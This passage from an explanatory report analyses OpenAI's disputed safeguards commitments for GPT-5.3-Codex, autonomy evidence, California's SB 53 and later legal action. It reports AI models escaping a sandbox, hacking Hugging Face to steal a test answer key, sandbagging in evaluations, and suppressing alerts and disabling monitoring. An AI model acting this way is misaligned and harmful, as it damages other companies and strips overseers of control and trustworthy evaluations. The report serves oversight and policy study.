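
OpenAI has to cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these claims. It can therefore argue in a safeguards report that the model lacks autonomy, but that argument is not a reason to skip the report.

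The difference determines who has to prove what. If autonomy is a condition for the requirement, OpenAI doesn't have to act until somebody finds that a model has it. If a lack of autonomy is a claim, OpenAI has to support it with evidence, which the Safety Advisory Group judges. The appendix gives tests of long-range autonomy as suitable evidence, if they show that the model "cannot act autonomously as described in the threat model".

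This reading reconciles all four passages better than either side's. In the risk column, OpenAI explains why it worries about misaligned models with hacking skills. In the safeguards column, it commits to dealing with them, and the appendix allows it to do so by showing that a particular model isn't autonomous enough. This reading is also fairly lenient, because a company with good tests could meet the requirement without building new protections.

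OpenAI could reply that it did this in substance. The card discusses autonomy within its public summary of the cybersecurity Safeguards Report, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the Safety Advisory Group had agreed the model did not show long-range autonomy. The appendix is also only illustrative, so OpenAI may use other kinds of evidence. But a claim in a safeguards report still needs enough evidence, and OpenAI's position was weak on this point.

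### OpenAI's evidence on autonomy

The first version of the framework included long-range autonomy in a category called Model Autonomy. For OpenAI, long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it. In April 2025, OpenAI made it a separate Research Category and committed to working towards rigorous tests. Ten months later, OpenAI wrote that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and had been relying on proxies, naming only Terminal-Bench.

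Terminal-Bench is a reasonable test of command-line skill, but a poor basis for ruling out autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex, so if the test tracks autonomy, the newer model was substantially more autonomous. OpenAI had also set no threshold, so nobody could say what score would have been too high.

The spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed this. Expert judgment can be very useful when tests are poor, but OpenAI's card doesn't specify what the experts examined, what they would have counted as autonomy, or whether any of them disagreed.

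Critics also cited OpenAI's own descriptions of the model. The card opens by recommending GPT-5.3-Codex for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's publicity about how autonomously the model works made it rather plausible that the model was High in autonomy. This is weak evidence by itself, since a programming agent that can work for hours on an assigned task may still be unable to run an attack without direction.

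The card's cybersecurity results are more awkward for OpenAI because they concern attacks. OpenAI read the Cyber Range results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI saw the model make progress for tens of hours. But most of the Cyber Range networks had no defenders, and CAISI's specialists may have steered the model.

The best evidence for OpenAI's position was that the model failed all of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which resemble the framework's definition quite closely. The model also tended to ask for hints or give up, which doesn't suggest long-range autonomy. OpenAI didn't cite these results in its discussion of autonomy, although they support its case far better than Terminal-Bench does. That support would have weakened a month later, when GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five of the scenarios.

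OpenAI could also have cited an outside assessment from November. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models with respect to the dangers of automating AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and survives outside its developer's control. The assessment covered about the next six months, which included the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that can't survive on its own in the outside world is probably not very good at long undirected campaigns either. But METR did not assess what a model with High hacking skills could do from inside OpenAI's network, where it would already have access to computers and code. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the assessment before METR published it.

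### What METR's time horizons measure

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy when an earlier, less advanced model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously. METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of this ability. METR published its estimate for GPT-5.2, the longest it had reported so far, on 4 February, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. It published its estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February, after the release.

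| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes |

These are the same kind of measure as Lyptus Research's time horizons for hacking, with the length of a task again counted in hours of expert work. The last column requires success in 80 percent of attempts instead of half. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the calculation. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each model try every task several times. It then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time an expert needs and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

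*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the two horizons in the table imply that β is about 0.65. On that curve, the model would complete a task that takes an expert 20 hours about one time in three.

These numbers measure how difficult a task a model can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly says they are not the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check. Agents do worse on messier work, and attacking a defended network is extremely messy.

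The estimates are imprecise, too. The confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, which would put GPT-5.3-Codex anywhere from about 3 to 13 hours. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its 50% horizons for recent models by up to 20 percent. Even with the full reduction, both models in the table would stay above five hours. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent estimates by up to 35 percent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the strongest models had nearly saturated its set of tasks, so METR would need longer tasks to measure their successors.

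METR's results therefore don't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, but they make it hard to be confident that it didn't, because the model sometimes completed tasks that would take an expert several days. GPT-5.3-Codex scored no higher than GPT-5.2, but this offers little reassurance. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2 below High in cybersecurity, so under its own reading of the framework that model's autonomy didn't matter. The same level of autonomy became important with GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability in cybersecurity.

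### Monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI did monitor the models it deployed internally, starting about five months before the launch. The monitoring grew out of earlier work on checking models' written reasoning for deception. By February it covered all internal use of Codex through OpenAI's standard harnesses, but presumably not employees' use of the model in custom software.

The monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it reviewed the model's actions after they happened. If the model had sent confidential files to an outside server, the monitor might have alerted OpenAI's staff, but only after the files had been sent. OpenAI acknowledged that such a system doesn't prevent harm, or stop a model from subverting other safeguards, well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

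This admission meant that OpenAI couldn't argue that its oversight already met the requirement, even if the requirement applied. OpenAI was also stricter with itself than it had to be, because Appendix C.2 lists after-the-fact review of logged actions among the possible safeguards, along with monitors that block harmful actions and rules that require human approval.

OpenAI inferred a low propensity for misalignment from this monitoring and could have based a safeguards report on that inference. Under the appendix, a clean record in past deployments can be evidence that a model's values are sound. The report would have had to explain why the model sometimes sandbagged in Apollo's tests without being given a goal. Stein-Perlman had also warned that good behaviour under observation is weak evidence against scheming, because a model could take harmful actions so rarely that none occurs during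 testing.

The card gives no figures for how many sessions the monitor reviewed, how many it flagged or how much deliberate misbehaviour it would catch. METR had recently tested monitors by giving agents a second task to pursue alongside their official one and recording how often another model detected it. OpenAI could have measured its own monitor's detection rate with a similar test, and readers could then have judged how much reassurance to take from the absence of alarming findings.

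### Two standards for uncertainty

OpenAI knew about as little for certain regarding the model's autonomy as it did regarding its hacking ability, but it drew opposite conclusions.

| | Cybersecurity | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Three dedicated tests | Proxies such as Terminal-Bench |
| Threshold set in advance | Yes, though unpublished | None |
| What OpenAI said it knew | No "definitive evidence" that the model is High | No evidence "yet" that the model has the capability |
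| Decision | Treat the model as High | Treat the model as lacking it |

Mowshowitz had praised the "cannot rule out" rule for cybersecurity, and he thought the same rule settled this dispute even on OpenAI's reading of the framework. He argued that if the safeguards depend on autonomy and OpenAI can't rule autonomy out, OpenAI should act as though the model has it until a better test shows otherwise.

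OpenAI has two possible defences. One is that it applied the precautionary rule in cybersecurity only after the model had passed three tests, so it had signs of danger, whereas no test had shown long-range autonomy. But the model could not have crossed a threshold that OpenAI had never set. If a company may assume that a capability is absent until it has built a test for it, the company benefits from not building the test. A safety policy should not reward that delay, although nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the work for that reason.

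The other defence is that the rule applies only to Tracked Categories, and long-range autonomy is a Research Category. No company could install safeguards against every ability it hasn't yet learned to measure, so uncertainty about autonomy alone generally isn't a good reason to restrict a model. The defence is weaker here because OpenAI made autonomy the condition for a safeguard in a Tracked Category, so it needed some way to decide whether that condition was met. It could have started with a cautious threshold on the proxies it already used.

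OpenAI has since moved towards the critics' position on what internal use requires. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing another version of the framework in August, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes internal deployment as a separate stage at which the company tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be required earlier than the internal deployment at issue in February, and regardless of a model's cybersecurity rating. OpenAI was still working on a framework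 to turn these practices into rules.

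## The allegation under California law and what followed

A California law that took effect five weeks before the launch made OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework a legal question. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek a fine from a developer that violates its own framework.

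### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law. Its main duties fall on any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

- publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from its own internal use of models that might circumvent oversight;
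- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments, the role of outside testers and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework (a system card can serve as this report);
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days;
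- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law's threshold for harm is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

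Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the state doesn't have to show that anybody was harmed. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for the safeguards in it. A company may change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

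### The Midas Project's allegation

Five days after the launch, Nolan reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards in its framework. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because, in his view, the law requires a company only to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of breaking it.

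OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Neither Nolan's report nor Gallagher's later account for the Midas Project mentions a formal complaint to the state.

In such a case, the state could have alleged that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, which is the simpler claim, or that it made a misleading statement about its compliance. Gallagher points out that OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with a High rating, but conceded near the end that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

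The framework's ambiguity would help OpenAI much more against the second charge. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, and OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the same document. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what the disputed clause required, whether or not OpenAI sincerely believed its own reading.

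Even a successful case would have cost OpenAI little money. Gallagher compares the maximum penalty with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation, which is 730,000 times as large. A finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably have hurt it more than the fine.

### Which document was legally binding

The allegation also holds only if the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February, which it probably was. The law had required a published framework since January, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding. OpenAI's spokesperson, in the reply that Nolan quotes, defended the release under that framework and did not argue that a different document applied.

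OpenAI's position changed on 28 May, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the separate document for California and the European Union. OpenAI states there that this document "is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. OpenAI kept using the Preparedness Framework but now described it as its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

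| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| Cybersecurity levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, of which the upper two closely match High and Critical |
| Loss of control | No Tracked Category, though related abilities are Research Categories | A category with three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
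| Misalignment safeguards | Required for large-scale internal deployment at the High cybersecurity level, though the conditions are in dispute | "Appropriate" mitigations, with no specific requirement for each tier |

The new document is broader in some ways, since it covers much smaller disasters and treats loss of control as a separate risk. OpenAI also wrote the "cannot rule out" approach into it. OpenAI promises that when it accepts a risk, it will document its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold.

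But the new document would make an allegation like the one in February much harder to prove. The Midas Project could point to a line in a table and ask whether OpenAI had done what it said. A future critic would have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate" or that the remaining risk was not "acceptable", and OpenAI makes both judgements itself. The document also covers only some internal use, as OpenAI says that the processes apply to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where a model might circumvent oversight.

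The May document presumably can't excuse any violation in February, because the question would be whether OpenAI followed the framework it had at the time.

### Does the law punish good commitments?

A common objection to laws like SB 53 is that they penalise the companies that promise most, because detailed rules are much easier to break than vague ones. In August 2025, for example, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. Outsiders could easily spot the discrepancy because xAI had set a numerical limit.

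The best reply is in Johnston's description of the law. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking a promise that is still in force, but not for making an ambitious promise or withdrawing one. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending the disputed clause before the launch and publishing its reasons. An unenforceable promise also has little value to the public, and a company that expects to keep its commitments has less to fear from a law that makes them binding.

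The reply is a stronger response to the charge of unfairness than to the worry about incentives. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate legal framework that Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. OpenAI did something similar in May. SB 53 relied on voluntary frameworks for its substance, and these two leading developers responded by moving their legal obligations to vaguer documents, without having to drop their more detailed policies.

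Binding commitments can also distort how a company assesses its models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI faced the same kind of pressure in its February decision on autonomy, since on its reading the safeguards were required only if the model had that capability.

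Gallagher proposes that an independent body write the standards, as one does for company accounts in the United States, and that outsiders check compliance. She cites Dean Ball, who considers it a strength that the law is not prescriptive, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define best practices. Both views are compatible with outside audits, but an audit would reveal little if the framework were vague.

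### The Hugging Face incident

The risk described in the disputed clause materialized in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet.

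The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models had permission to hack within the test, but nobody had told them to leave it or attack another company.

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions, stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. In a 4 August letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) said the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key to cheat on a safety evaluation.

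SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident to the state, according to KQED. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none occurred. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED reads the exception for tests as covering OpenAI's test. That reading isn't certain, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. Still, the state would have had to prove both the deception and the increase in catastrophic risk.

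### What the incident says about February

Critics immediately connected the incident with the earlier dispute. Johnston told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*) that OpenAI had excused itself in February by saying its model lacked long-range autonomy. He argued that the models that hacked Hugging Face clearly had it, "so where are the safeguards now".

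His point is strong as a criticism of OpenAI in July. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High in cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. If that counts as long-range autonomy, OpenAI's and its critics' readings of the framework lead to the same requirement. OpenAI could still argue that the clause covers "large-scale internal deployment" and that a hacking test is not a deployment. The wording might support that argument, but then the framework would not cover the situation in which OpenAI's models escaped.

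But the incident is poor evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. The models involved were newer, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better than GPT-5.3-Codex on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. At least one other model involved was more capable than Sol, so the attack doesn't show what Sol could have done alone. OpenAI may have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, even though the company had no good test for it.

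The incident does weaken the case for OpenAI's approach of assuming that autonomy is absent until a test detects it. The attack came only five months after the February card. In May, OpenAI was still calling most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, so its models acquired the capability before the company had a settled way to measure it. If OpenAI had made a more cautious assumption in February, it would have had a reason to build the safeguards earlier, regardless of what GPT-5.3-Codex itself could do.

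It also exposed a gap in the internal monitoring that OpenAI had cited in February. OpenAI said in August that it had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

### OpenAI's pause and its request for a stricter law

OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI was using smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

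Three days later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

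That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack and would have addressed a gap. But it would not require monitoring for a model that sabotaged its developer's safety research, one of the dangers OpenAI had described in the February card. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to prevent models from bypassing internal controls.

The request reversed OpenAI's earlier position. The company had opposed California's previous AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and had not supported SB 53 until after he signed it. Calvin found the company's account of its support "a little funny", but welcomed its acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release. California's legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

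### California's investigation and lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and announced a subpoena on 1 October, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are older and broader than SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. No court has tested these claims yet.

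SB 53 could still be relevant, because California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. But the older laws suit the state's aims better. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

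OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer to the February dispute than the Hugging Face attack is, because it involves internal deployment and the kind of behaviour that the disputed clause was meant to address. Like the attack, though, it concerns later models, and the Associated Press describes the lawsuit as a response to the July incident. The court might therefore not decide whether OpenAI was required to have misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

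### The unfinished revision

In February, OpenAI promised to clarify the disputed clause in a future version of the Preparedness Framework. In August, it promised a larger revision that would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to its April 2025 update of the framework. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the disputed wording is apparently unchanged.

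OpenAI's practice has changed much more than its published rules. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

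A model could still do a lot of damage in an hour, so this still works partly by catching harm after it has begun. But the requirement depends on how capable a model is, and it applies even if OpenAI hasn't found that the model has long-range autonomy. That is close to what the critics wanted in February, but OpenAI set the threshold at GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.3-Codex would fall below it.
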